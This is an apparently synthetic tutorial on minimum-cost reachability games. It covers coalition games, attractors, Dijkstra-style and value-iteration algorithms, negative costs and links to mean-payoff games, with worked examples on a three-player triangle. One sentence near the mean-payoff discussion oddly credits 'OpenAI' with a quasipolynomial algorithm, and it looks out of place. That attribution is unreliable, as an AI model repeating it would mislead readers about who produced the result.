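# Minimum-cost reachability games against a coalition: computing values, extracting strategies and using PRISM-games

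## What is a minimum-cost reachability game, and what is each player's coalition game?

In a minimum-cost reachability game, two sides move a token from vertex to vertex on a graph whose edges have costs. The *minimiser* wants the token to reach a target vertex at the lowest total cost, which counts as infinite if the token never arrives. The *maximiser* wants the total to be as high as possible. Without the maximiser, the game is the problem of finding a minimum-cost path through a graph.

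Computer scientists use such games to design controllers. The minimiser is the machine or program being designed, which must finish a task without wasting time or energy, and the maximiser stands for everything the designer cannot control. But many systems have more than two parties, each with its own destination and costs, and these parties rarely want to harm one another. To find out what one party can guarantee by itself, researchers nevertheless assume that all the others act together against it as a single opponent. This turns a game with n players into n two-player games, to which algorithms for two-player games apply. The two-player game for player i is the *coalition game* of player i.

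### The game with n players

The board is a directed graph with a set V of vertices and a set E of edges. Each vertex belongs to exactly one player, and player i's vertices form the set Vᵢ. When the token is on a vertex in Vᵢ, player i moves it along one of the outgoing edges. Players never move at the same time, and every player sees every move. By convention, every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck and follows an infinite path v₀, v₁, v₂, and so on, called a *play*. A finite initial part of a play is a *history*.

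What the players want is a separate ingredient. Main (2023), in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, gives each player i a target set Tᵢ of vertices and a weight function wᵢ, which assigns a non-negative whole number to every edge. If vₖ is the first vertex of the play that lies in Tᵢ, then

costᵢ = wᵢ(v₀, v₁) + wᵢ(v₁, v₂) + … + wᵢ(vₖ₋₁, vₖ),

and if the play never visits Tᵢ, then costᵢ = +∞.

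Player i's cost is the sum of the costs of the edges that the token crosses before it first reaches Tᵢ, including edges that other players chose. Later edges add nothing to this cost, although the token keeps moving and other players may not have reached their targets. If the token never reaches Tᵢ, player i's cost is infinite. This is a modelling decision, and it means that a player prefers any finite cost to never reaching the target. So if the token circles forever along zero-cost edges without reaching Tᵢ, player i's cost is infinite even though the running total stays at zero.

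A *strategy* of player i is a function that takes any history ending in a vertex of Vᵢ and returns the next vertex. The choice may depend on the entire history, so a player may leave a vertex by one edge on the first visit and by another on the second. A strategy is *memoryless* if its choice depends only on the current vertex. Together, the starting vertex and all players' strategies determine the whole play.

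### A game with three players

An example graph has four vertices. Vertex a belongs to player 1, b to player 2 and c to player 3. The fourth vertex, t, is the target of all three players, and its only outgoing edge is a loop to itself.

| Edge | Who chooses it | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Cost to player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | player 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → t | player 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
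| b → c | player 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b → t | player 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| c → a | player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c → t | player 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

At each of a, b and c, the owner can either end the game by moving to t or pass the token on around the triangle. Starting from a, if player 1 moves straight to t, the three players' costs are (6, 2, 2). If player 1 passes and player 2 ends the game, the costs are (3, 6, 2). If player 2 also passes and player 3 ends the game, they are (5, 3, 6). If everybody always passes, the token goes round forever and all three costs are infinite.

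With these numbers, a player who holds the token would be better off if either of the next two players ended the game instead, but if nobody ends it, nobody reaches the target.

### Building the coalition game of player i

The construction takes the n-player game and changes who owns what:

1. Keep the graph as it is, with all its vertices and edges.
2. Let the minimiser own Vᵢ, the vertices of player i.
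3. Let the maximiser own all the other vertices, whoever had them before.
4. Keep the weight function wᵢ and the target set Tᵢ, and discard those of all the other players.

The minimiser tries to make costᵢ small, and the maximiser tries to make it large. The game is therefore *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

A vertex that was another player's target is now an ordinary vertex, which the token may cross without consequence. The maximiser stands for several players, but they do not need to communicate during play. Each of them sees the whole history, so a coalition strategy splits into one strategy per member, and the members only have to agree on it beforehand.

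It follows from step 4 that player i's coalition game does not depend on the other players' cost functions, as Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe (2012) note in *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria*. Player i can therefore work out what it can guarantee by knowing only the graph, which vertices are its own, and its own costs and targets.

In the example the construction yields three games on the same triangle.

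| Coalition game of | Minimiser moves at | Maximiser moves at | Cost of a → t | Cost of b → t | Cost of c → t | Cost of each triangle edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 | a | b and c | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| player 2 | b | a and c | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| player 3 | c | a and b | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

### The value of a coalition game

Fix a starting vertex v and suppose that the minimiser has to announce its strategy σ first. The maximiser studies σ and answers with the strategy τ that makes it cost the most. The best result that the minimiser can achieve on these terms is the *upper value* of v:

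upper value = inf over σ of ( sup over τ of costᵢ ).

Now reverse the order, so that the maximiser announces τ and the minimiser answers. The best that the maximiser can do is the *lower value*:

lower value = sup over τ of ( inf over σ of costᵢ ).

Here inf and sup are the minimum and the maximum, except that they also make sense when no single strategy attains the extreme.

Answering the other side's plan is never worse than announcing one's own first, so the lower value never exceeds the upper value. In some games it is strictly smaller. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) mentions rock-paper-scissors, where the players move simultaneously and any announced plan can be beaten. In a coalition game the players take turns and see each other's moves, and the two values are equal at every vertex. A game with this property is *determined*, and the number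 the two values share at a vertex v is the *value* of v.

Main's proof for non-negative whole-number costs turns the game into a win-or-lose game for each whole number α, which the minimiser wins if it reaches the target at a cost of at most α. Whenever the minimiser wins a play, it does so after finitely many moves, when the token enters the target, and nothing that happens later can undo the win. This kind of winning condition is called *open*. By a classical theorem, one of the two players has a winning strategy in every turn-based game with an open winning condition. So for each α, either the minimiser can keep the cost to α or less, or the maximiser can force it to α + 1 or more.

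If the maximiser wins for every α, both values are infinite. Otherwise, let α be the smallest one for which the minimiser wins. The minimiser can keep the cost at or below α, and the maximiser can keep it from falling below α because it wins the game for α − 1 (if α is 0, no lower cost exists). The lower and upper values therefore both equal α.

Minimum-cost reachability games remain determined when some costs are negative. In *To Reach or not to Reach?*, Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2014) prove this for arbitrary integer costs using Martin's theorem, a far more general result about infinite games. With negative costs, the value can also be minus infinity.

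The value is the cost that the minimiser can get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. The maximiser can stop it from guaranteeing anything lower. When costs are whole numbers and the value is finite, "arbitrarily close" means "exactly", because whole numbers cannot get arbitrarily close to a finite limit without reaching it. An infinite value may not be attained by any strategy, as Main shows with an example on an infinite graph. The vertices are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the minimiser can walk from vertex k to the target at a cost of k. From one further vertex, the maximiser can send the token to any numbered vertex at a cost of 1. The maximiser can force a cost above any bound by choosing a large enough number, so the value at this vertex is infinite. But whichever number it chooses, the minimiser can then reach the target at a finite cost, so no strategy of the maximiser attains the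 value. A strategy that attains the value is *optimal*. On finite graphs without negative costs, both players always have an optimal strategy.

### A guarantee, not a prediction

Suppose the value of player 1's coalition game at some vertex is 10. Then player 1 has a strategy that keeps its cost to at most 10, whatever the others do and for whatever reason. Its actual cost may well be lower. The value is an upper bound that player 1 can guarantee, and it would be a poor prediction of how the others will play.

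Designers sometimes need exactly this guarantee. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a controller for a hydroelectric dam. If the controller lets the water rise too high, rain may flood the dam, although a drought or a request for electricity could also lower the level in time. It is sensible to model the weather as an adversary, even though it has no intentions, because the dam has to be safe in every case.

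The same assumption looks odd when the "environment" consists of agents with their own goals. Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe observe that the goals of selfish agents are usually neither the same nor opposed. In the three-player example, suppose that player 1 always passes the token from a to b. In player 1's coalition game, the maximiser can then keep passing it from b to c and from c back to a forever. Player 1 never reaches the goal, which is the maximiser's best possible result. But the real players 2 and 3 would also incur infinite cost, although player 2 could have ended the cycle at b for a cost of 5, and player 3 at c for a cost of 4. The coalition game does not account for this because step 4 of the construction discards their costs.

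Brice gives an even simpler example, though for a different purpose. Two people are asked, one after the other, to sign a document, and both earn money if and only if both sign. The first person cannot guarantee any money alone, because the second may refuse. But refusing would cost the second person money too, and hardly anybody would expect it. Game theorists call a threat to refuse non-credible, because carrying it out would go against the interests of the person who made it. The maximiser of a coalition game can carry out such threats, so the value can be much worse for the player than any reasonable expectation about real play. Forecasting real play takes other concepts, such as the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

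### Why one game is not enough

Each player needs a separate coalition game because each has a different cost to minimise. In the example, vertex b belongs to the minimiser in player 2's coalition game, and the edge from b to t costs 5. In the other two games, b belongs to the maximiser, and the same edge costs 2 or 1. A zero-sum game has a single cost that one side minimises and the other maximises, but here there are three costs, each minimised by a different player. Adding them would give a single cost, but player 1 could not determine from a bound on the sum what it can secure for itself.

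The construction doesn't require player 2's instructions for vertex b to match, so player 2 may end up with three different ones: one for lowering its own cost, one for raising player 1's and one for raising player 3's.

In *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games*, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019) associate exactly one coalition game with each player. Each game has a value at every vertex, so changing the starting vertex doesn't require a new game. In the example, three games give all the values for every possible starting vertex.

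### Shortest paths and the logic of coalitions

The literature has several names for nearly the same object. Main uses the name "shortest-path games", as do Bertrand and colleagues in their textbook, although they acknowledge that "shortest" is loose because the players care about a path's cost, not its number of edges. Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe use "reachability-price game". In the quantitative reachability games of the 2019 paper, every edge costs 1, so the cost is the number of steps. The name "min-cost reachability game" comes from the 2014 paper, which introduced these games as a step towards another kind of game that has no target.

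That paper also relates these games to the classical shortest-path problem. With only one player, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest path when no cost is negative, and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm handles negative costs. Khachiyan and colleagues extended Dijkstra's algorithm to two-player games with non-negative costs.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what groups of players can bring about, also sets some players against all the rest. Its operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means that the players in the set C have strategies that ensure some property, whatever the remaining players do. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, extends this operator to games with chance and implements the result as an extension of PRISM, a program for checking the properties of probabilistic systems. The paper defines the operator by giving all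 vertices of the players in C to one side and all other vertices to the opposing side. When C = {i}, the vertices are divided as in the coalition game of player i.

The word "coalition" has different meanings in the two literatures. In ATL, it refers to the set C of players whose abilities are being considered, which may contain only player i. In player i's coalition game, it refers to all players except i.

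## How are the values computed when no cost is negative?

In player 1's coalition game on the triangle, the cost that player 1 can guarantee from a depends on what it can guarantee from b, which depends on c, which depends on a again. The two standard methods for non-negative costs both get around this circularity. A two-player version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds an order in which each value depends only on values already known. Value iteration starts every vertex except the target at infinity and corrects the values round by round. Telling the finite values from the infinite ones is easier, because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the costs.

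### Finding the vertices of infinite value

On a finite graph without negative costs, a vertex has infinite value exactly when the minimiser cannot force the token from there into the target. The vertices from which it can do so form the *attractor* of the target. To construct the attractor, start with the target vertices alone. In each round, add

- every minimiser vertex with at least one edge into the current set, and
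- every maximiser vertex whose edges all lead into the current set.

Stop when a round adds nothing. On a graph with n vertices, at most n − 1 rounds add anything.

From a vertex that joined the attractor in round k, the minimiser can move to one that joined earlier, and the maximiser must do so. The minimiser can therefore bring the token to the target in at most n − 1 moves, and if W is the largest cost of any edge, the value is at most (n − 1)W. Outside the attractor, no minimiser vertex has an edge into it and every maximiser vertex has an edge that stays out, so the maximiser can keep the token away from the target forever.

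In player 1's game, a joins in round 1 because it has an edge to t. Both edges of c then lead into the set, so c joins in round 2, and b joins in round 3. All values are finite. Without the edge from a to t, no vertex would join, because the maximiser could keep the token moving around the triangle.

To avoid rechecking every vertex in every round, Bertrand and colleagues keep a counter at each maximiser vertex. Whenever a vertex joins the attractor, the algorithm goes through its incoming edges. If an edge comes from a minimiser vertex, that vertex joins immediately. If it comes from a maximiser vertex, the algorithm raises that vertex's counter by one, and the vertex joins when the counter equals its number of outgoing edges. The algorithm handles each edge only once, so it runs in O(m) time on a graph with m edges. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook's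 published edition, considers this algorithm the most fundamental result in the book.

A vertex can have an infinite value even if the minimiser can reach the target from it when the opponent allows it. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) distinguishes such vertices from those where the minimiser cannot reach the target even with the opponent's help. In the paper's example, a robot has to grasp a bin that a person can move away at any time. The robot cannot guarantee that it will grasp the bin, but it should still try because the person may leave the bin in place.

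### Dijkstra's algorithm with an opponent

Write x(v) for the value of vertex v and w(v, u) for player i's cost of the edge from v to u. The values satisfy these equations:

- x(t) = 0 for every target vertex t;
- x(v) = min over edges v → u of ( w(v, u) + x(u) ) if v belongs to the minimiser;
- x(v) = max over edges v → u of ( w(v, u) + x(u) ) if v belongs to the maximiser.

With no maximiser, these are the equations for shortest paths to the target. Dijkstra's algorithm solves them by working backwards from the target. It keeps a candidate value for every vertex and repeatedly *settles* the vertex with the smallest candidate, which means that this candidate becomes final.

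*On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2007) extends Dijkstra's algorithm to handle an opponent, using a method that first appeared in *Extending Dijkstra's Algorithm to Maximize the Shortest Path* (Khachiyan, Gurvich and Zhao, 2006). In interdiction problems, an adversary removes edges from a network to make the shortest path to a target as long as possible. In one variant, the adversary may block all outgoing edges but one at certain vertices, and none at the others. Blocking all edges but one amounts to choosing the next move, so the vertices where the adversary can block edges are maximiser vertices and the others are minimiser vertices.

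For the coalition game, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Settle the target at 0 and give every other vertex the candidate ∞.
2. After settling a vertex u, go through all edges v → u from unsettled vertices v. The *price* of such an edge is w(v, u) + x(u).
3. If v belongs to the minimiser, its candidate is the lowest price so far. If v belongs to the maximiser, its candidate stays at ∞ until the algorithm has settled all of v's successors, and then becomes the highest price.
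4. Settle the unsettled vertex with the smallest candidate and return to step 2. Stop when every vertex has a final value or all remaining candidates are infinite.

The vertices left over at the end have infinite value, so this algorithm doesn't need the attractor as a preliminary.

Step 3 treats the two players differently, which is the main change from the one-player algorithm. A minimiser state gets a candidate value from its first settled successor, and a better edge found later only lowers that candidate. A maximiser state has to wait until all its successors are settled, because any unsettled one might turn out to give the highest value.

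Here is the run for player 1's game:

| Settled | Candidate of a | Candidate of b | Candidate of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t at 0 | 6 | ∞ (c unsettled) | ∞ (a unsettled) |
| a at 6 | final | ∞ (c unsettled) | max(3, 1 + 6) = 7 |
| c at 7 | final | max(2, 1 + 7) = 8 | final |
| b at 8 | final | final | final |

Player 1 can guarantee a cost of 6 from a by ending the game there. Passing the token to b would risk a cost of 1 + 8 = 9.

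### Why a settled value is final

Khachiyan and colleagues prove the algorithm correct by induction on the settled vertices. The induction step must show that if u has the smallest candidate, r, among the unsettled vertices, then the value of u is r.

The minimiser can guarantee a cost of at most r from u. If it owns u, it takes the edge with price r. If the maximiser owns u, every edge from u leads to a settled vertex at a price of at most r.

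For the other direction, suppose the maximiser keeps the token among the unsettled vertices for as long as it can, then takes the edge with the highest price and plays optimally from there. To reach the target, the token must move from some unsettled vertex v to a settled one. If the minimiser makes this move, the cost from v onwards is at least the lowest price at v, which is v's candidate. If the maximiser makes it, v has no unsettled successor, and the cost from v onwards is at least the highest price at v, which is then v's candidate. No candidate is smaller than r, so in both cases this cost is at least r. The edges taken from u to v cannot lower the total, since none has a negative cost.

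That last step fails when costs can be negative, even without an opponent. Suppose the minimiser owns two vertices, p and q. The edge p → t costs 3, p → q costs −4 and q → t costs 5. The algorithm settles p at 3, because q's candidate is 5. But the path from p to t through q costs only −4 + 5 = 1.

If a game has negative costs but no cycle with a negative total, Khachiyan and colleagues make its costs nonnegative with an older technique, due to Gallai. It gives each vertex v a suitable number ε(v) and replaces w(v, u) by w(v, u) + ε(v) − ε(u). Along a path from s to t, the added terms sum to ε(s) − ε(t), so all paths between the same two vertices change by the same amount and the best choices stay the same. In the example, ε(p) = 4 and ε(q) = ε(t) = 0 turn the three costs into 7, 0 and 5. The algorithm then settles both q and p at 5, and subtracting ε(p) = 4 gives p its correct value of 1.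 The technique does not work when some cycle has a negative total, because it leaves the totals of cycles unchanged.

### Running time

The algorithm takes O(m + n log n) time if it uses a Fibonacci heap to find the smallest candidate, regardless of how large the costs are. In 2007 this matched the best known bound of its kind for ordinary shortest paths, so adding an opponent did not worsen the bound. If every edge costs 1, a breadth-first search is enough and takes O(m + n) time. The value of a vertex is then the round in which it joins the attractor.

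An opponent makes the problem harder to split among many processors. Shortest-path problems parallelise well, but Khachiyan and colleagues point out that the game is P-complete, so it probably doesn't. It remains P-complete even if the task is only to decide whether a value is finite, on graphs without cycles where each vertex has two outgoing edges.

It is unclear whether algorithms for such games can avoid sorting-like work altogether. It is not known whether linear time is possible even for a related kind of game, in which the payoff depends only on the terminal vertex where play ends. Chechik and colleagues announced a linear-time algorithm for that game in 2016, but *Bottleneck Paths Reduce to Deterministic Graphical Games* (Gorbachev, 2026) gives a counterexample. The paper also shows that any linear-time algorithm that, like theirs, only compares payoffs would settle a long-standing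 open question about finding the path whose worst edge is as good as possible.

### Value iteration from infinity

Value iteration uses the same equations but doesn't look for a good order. It starts with 0 at the target and ∞ everywhere else, puts these numbers into the right-hand sides, and takes the results as the new numbers. It repeats this until a round changes nothing. In player 1's game the equations are

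x(a) = min(6, 1 + x(b)), x(b) = max(2, 1 + x(c)), x(c) = max(3, 1 + x(a)).

| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 6 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 6 | ∞ | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Brihaye and colleagues show that the number at v after k rounds is the value of a game in which the cost is infinite unless the minimiser reaches the target within k moves. Player 1 can't force the token from b to t in two moves, so b still has ∞ after round 2. The numbers never increase from one round to the next, because a higher move limit gives the minimiser more options.

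Starting from infinity matters because the equations may have several solutions. Suppose the minimiser owns u, which has an edge to t at cost 5 and an edge to v at cost 0, and the only edge from v leads back to u at cost 0. Both u and v have value 5, but the equations x(u) = min(5, x(v)) and x(v) = x(u) hold for any common number from 0 to 5. An iteration that starts from 0 stays at 0, which would be correct only if circling forever counted as reaching t. An iteration that starts from infinity comes down to 5 and stays there. Brihaye and colleagues prove that the values are the greatest solution of the equations, which is the one that iteration from infinity finds.

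*Featured Games* (2020) presents the method as folklore and gives a running time that grows linearly with the largest cost. The order in which Dijkstra's algorithm settles vertices gives a bound that doesn't depend on the costs. The value of the k-th vertex settled after the target depends only on vertices settled earlier, so it is correct after at most k rounds. All finite values are therefore correct after n − 1 rounds, and one more round confirms that nothing changes. Each round goes through all m edges, so the total is O(nm). The triangle has n = 4 and needs all n − 1 = 3 rounds.

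This method is slower than Dijkstra's algorithm in the worst case, but it is simpler to program. It also extends to negative costs, although the number of rounds can then depend on how large the costs are.

### The values of all three games

The same calculations for players 2 and 3 complete the example.

| Coalition game of | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
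| player 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| player 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In player 2's game, Dijkstra's algorithm settles b at 5, then a at max(2, 1 + 5) = 6, and then c at max(1, 1 + 6) = 7. Ending the game is player 2's best choice at b, because min(5, 1 + 7) = 5. In player 3's game, value iteration gives (∞, ∞, 4), (∞, 5, 4) and then (6, 5, 4) for (a, b, c), and the equation for c holds because min(4, 1 + 6) = 4.

Since every cost here is positive, the equations have only one non-negative solution, so a reader can check any row of the table by substituting it into them. Each player's value at its own vertex is the cost of ending the game there. Passing the token on never lowers the player's cost, because the coalition would send it all the way round.

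### When Dijkstra's shortcut works

Sanada, Montacute and Phalakarn (2026), in *A Coalgebraic Dijkstra Algorithm*, work out what Dijkstra-style methods have in common. Their general problem includes games in which one player picks a set of moves and the opponent picks a move from that set. Coalition games fit this form because each set at a minimiser vertex contains a single edge, and the only set at a maximiser vertex contains all the edges.

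The condition, called *expansiveness*, is that a step never produces a value better than that of any vertex it may lead to. For costs, this means that the total never falls as a path gets longer. If a type of problem satisfies the condition, the algorithm is correct on every finite graph. Otherwise, under mild technical assumptions, the algorithm gives a wrong answer on some graph. Games with non-negative costs satisfy the condition, and the running time is again O(m + n log n) if evaluating a set of moves takes constant time.

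The condition fails when costs are negative or when they are discounted, so that later costs count for less. With a discount factor of one half, a move that costs 1 and leads to a vertex of value 10 gives 1 + 5 = 6, which is less than 10. The condition also fails for random moves, at least when the value is the probability of reaching a target, because an average over several successors can be better than the worst of them.

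Such conditions are easy to get wrong. Sanada and colleagues discuss Bardi and López's Dijkstra-type algorithm for discounted games. Bardi and López's draft stated a condition that they replaced with a stricter one in the published version. If the stricter condition must hold for any number of steps, it forces all moves to have the same cost.

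## What changes when some costs are negative?

A negative cost is a gain for the minimiser, such as the energy that an electric vehicle recovers while rolling downhill. Dijkstra's algorithm fails on such games because a later gain can make a settled value wrong. Value iteration from infinity still works, but the number of rounds can grow with the size of the costs, even on a graph with three vertices. Some vertices may also have a value of minus infinity, because the minimiser can go round a cycle with a negative total any number of times before heading for the target.

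*Pseudopolynomial Iterative Algorithm to Solve Total-Payoff Games and Min-Cost Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that handles both. All costs are integers, and W is now the largest absolute value of any edge cost. The graph has |V| vertices, including a single target t, and |E| edges.

### The update operator

Every round of value iteration applies an operator F, which substitutes a list x of numbers into the right-hand sides of the equations from the previous section and returns the results as a new list F(x). A list that F leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point* and is a solution of the equations. The algorithm starts from the usual list x⁰, with 0 at t and +∞ everywhere else, and computes x¹ = F(x⁰), x² = F(x¹) and so on.

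As with non-negative costs, xⁱ(v) is the value of v when the minimiser must reach t within i moves, because the following argument doesn't depend on the signs of the costs. If no moves remain, the minimiser has succeeded only if the token is already on t, which gives x⁰. If i moves remain and the token goes from v to u, the move costs w(v, u) and the rest of the game is worth xⁱ⁻¹(u), since i − 1 moves remain. The owner of v picks the edge with the lowest sum if they are the minimiser and the highest sum otherwise, and F computes the result of this choice.

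The numbers still never rise from one round to the next. If they stop changing, they form a fixed point, and no other fixed point is greater at any vertex. To see why, let y be any fixed point. Then y is nowhere greater than x⁰, because both are 0 at t and x⁰ is infinite everywhere else. Applying F preserves this order, because raising numbers in its input never lowers a number in its output. Applying F i times leaves y unchanged and turns x⁰ into xⁱ, so y is nowhere greater than xⁱ.

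When all values are finite, this greatest fixed point is the list of values. No xⁱ(v) can lie below the value of v, because a deadline never helps the minimiser. Conversely, the minimiser has a strategy that guarantees the value of v, and all plays against it form a tree in which each branch ends on reaching t. Every vertex has finitely many successors, so by König's lemma an infinite tree would have an infinite branch. That branch would be a play that never reaches t and costs +∞, which is impossible because the strategy guarantees a finite value. So the tree has some finite depth m, the strategy meets the deadline m, and xᵐ(v) is at most the value of v.

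### A small game that takes 2W rounds

The paper's main example has only two vertices besides the target. The maximiser owns v₁, from which one edge leads to t at a cost of −W and another to v₂ at a cost of −1. The minimiser owns v₂, from which one edge leads to v₁ and another to t, both at a cost of 0. The equations are

x(v₁) = max(−W, −1 + x(v₂)), x(v₂) = min(x(v₁), 0).

| Round | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
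| 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | ∞ | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 |
| … | … | … |
| 2W | −W | −W + 1 |
| 2W + 1 | −W | −W |

Both values are −W. The maximiser can keep the cost from going below −W by moving to t as soon as the token reaches v₁. The minimiser can guarantee a cost of at most −W by sending the token back to v₁ on its first W visits to v₂ and to t on the next. This works because either the maximiser takes the edge that costs −W, or the token crosses the edge that costs −1 at least W times. The minimiser needs memory to count the visits.

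The numbers fall slowly because of the deadline. Each trip round the cycle takes two moves and gains the minimiser only 1. If the deadline is near, the maximiser does better to move to v₂, because the minimiser has time for only a few trips before it must go to t. Moving straight to t becomes the maximiser's best choice only when there is time for about W trips. After the number at v₂ first becomes finite in round 1, the numbers therefore take 2W more rounds to reach their final values, which is two million rounds on a three-vertex graph if W is a million.

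### Values of minus infinity

In some games the numbers would fall forever. Suppose the minimiser owns a vertex u with a loop of cost −1 and an edge to t of cost 0. The numbers at u are ∞, 0, −1, −2 and so on, and the value is −∞.

The algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues therefore replaces any number below −(|V| − 1)W with −∞. Here |V| = 2 and W = 1, so the cut-off is −1, and the number at u becomes −∞ in round 3, when it would otherwise have become −2.

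This is correct because of a connection to *mean-payoff games*, which have no target. The two sides move the token forever and compete over the long-run average cost per move. Brihaye and colleagues prove that, once all vertices of value +∞ are removed, a vertex has value −∞ exactly when its value in the mean-payoff game on the same graph is negative.

One direction is straightforward. If the minimiser can force a negative average, it can push the running total below any bound. It can then follow the attractor to t, which takes at most |V| − 1 moves and costs at most (|V| − 1)W. To guarantee a cost of at most −M, it waits until the total is at most −M − (|V| − 1)W before following the attractor. The vertices of value +∞ must be removed first because a negative average does not help a minimiser that cannot reach the target. For example, a vertex whose only edge is a loop of cost −1 has an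 average of −1 but a value of +∞.

For the other direction, suppose the minimiser can guarantee a cost below −(|V| − 1)W from v, and let the maximiser play any memoryless strategy. The resulting path to t must contain a cycle with negative total cost. Otherwise, removing all its cycles would not raise its cost and would leave a path with at most |V| − 1 edges, which costs at least −(|V| − 1)W. Since the maximiser always makes the same choice at the same vertex, the minimiser can repeat the negative cycle forever. So no memoryless strategy of the maximiser guarantees an average of 0 or more. Both players have optimal memoryless strategies in mean-payoff games, so the mean-payoff value of v is negative.

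The two directions together justify the cut-off. The numbers are never below the true values, so if a number is below −(|V| − 1)W, the true value is too. The minimiser can then force a negative average, so the value is −∞. Replacing the number with −∞ early is safe for the other vertices, because their numbers still approach their values from above.

Finding the vertices of value −∞ is as hard as finding the vertices of a mean-payoff game that have a negative value. A mean-payoff game can be turned into a reachability game by inserting extra vertices where necessary so that the players alternate, then adding a target and an edge of cost 0 to it from every minimiser vertex. No vertex has value +∞ in the new game, since the minimiser can move to the target at any of its turns. Doing so gives an average of 0, so the new edges never make an average negative. The vertices with a negative mean-payoff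 value are therefore exactly those with value −∞ in the new game.

This makes −∞ much harder to detect than +∞, for which the attractor is enough. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*). OpenAI now has a quasipolynomial one, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

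The test for −∞ is also useful in games with clocks, where costs depend partly on how long the players wait. Vialard and Ouaknine (2026) study such games under a limit on the total duration of play in *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games*. This limit bounds how much waiting can change the total cost, so a value of −∞ can come only from cycles whose moves have a negative total cost. To find the places with value −∞, they remove the clocks and use the algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues on the resulting reachability game.

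### How many rounds are enough?

Suppose first that all values are finite. A vertex that joins the attractor in round k gets its first finite number in round k of value iteration, and after |V| rounds every number is at most |V|W. No number can fall below −(|V| − 1)W, so each has a range of at most

|V|W + (|V| − 1)W = (2|V| − 1)W

left to fall through. Until the algorithm finishes, every round lowers at least one of the |V| numbers by at least 1. The numbers therefore settle after at most (2|V| − 1)W|V| + |V| rounds. Vertices of value +∞ keep their initial number throughout, and each vertex of value −∞ can add one round when its number jumps.

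The number of rounds is thus O(|V|²W), and each round goes through all the edges, so the running time is O(|V|²|E|W). For the two-vertex example, the bound is 15W + 3 rounds, several times the 2W + 1 that the algorithm takes, but the example shows that the number of rounds can grow linearly with W.

Such a running time is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that it is polynomial in the size of the graph and in the numerical size of the largest cost. It isn't polynomial in the length of the input, because a computer stores W in about log₂ W binary digits, and adding one digit can double the number of rounds. The algorithm is practical when costs are small integers, but costs in the billions can make it too slow even on a small graph.

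### Longest shortest paths

A closely related problem, the *longest-shortest-path problem*, already had a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov introduce the problem in *A Combinatorial Strongly Subexponential Strategy Improvement Algorithm for Mean Payoff Games*. The maximiser keeps one outgoing edge at each of its vertices and deletes the rest to make the shortest paths to t as long as possible.

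The longest-shortest-path problem and minimum-cost reachability games differ in the value they assign when the token never reaches t. In the longest-shortest-path problem, the length is −∞ if the minimiser can reach a negative cycle in the remaining graph, even if no path leads from the cycle to t. In a minimum-cost reachability game, circling forever costs +∞. Suppose the maximiser owns a vertex with a loop of cost −1 and an edge of cost 0 to t. In the reachability game, the maximiser stays on the loop and the value is +∞. In the longest-shortest-path problem, the loop would give −∞, so the maximiser moves to t and the length is 0.

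Björklund and colleagues chose their definition to solve mean-payoff games, where a negative cycle is good for the minimiser regardless of any target. They add a vertex t that the maximiser can move to from any of its vertices at a cost of 0. The maximiser can force a positive average from exactly those vertices whose longest shortest path to t is infinite.

Brihaye and colleagues expect that removing the vertices of value +∞ first would eliminate the discrepancy over negative cycles. Cycles whose costs sum to 0 are another obstacle, because the main version of the longest-shortest-path problem counts them as length 0. Björklund and colleagues also consider a version that counts them as +∞, but according to Brihaye and colleagues, the method for that version finds only whether a length is positive, not the length itself.

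Björklund and colleagues instead use *strategy improvement*, which fixes a strategy for the maximiser, computes the shortest paths against it, switches to an edge that would give a longer path, and repeats until no such edge exists. Strategy improvement and value iteration both have a worst-case bound of O(|V|²|E|W), but one can be much faster than the other on the same game. In the two-vertex example, strategy improvement can start with the edge from v₁ to t and finish immediately, because switching to v₂ would give only −1 − W. Value iteration takes 2W + 1 rounds.

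Brihaye and colleagues give an example that favours value iteration, a family of graphs with 2n + 1 vertices and very large costs on which strategy improvement can take 2ⁿ steps. For n = 15, value iteration needed 16 rounds and less than a millisecond. But the family comes from Björklund and colleagues, who use it to show that strategy improvement can be this slow when switches are made in a bad order. With their randomised order, the expected running time is 2 to the power O(√(n log n)) for a game with n vertices, however large the costs are, and value iteration has no comparable guarantee.

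### Working through the graph in components

A *strongly connected component* is a maximal set of vertices that can all reach one another. Once the token leaves a component, it cannot return. Brihaye and colleagues use this for two speed-ups.

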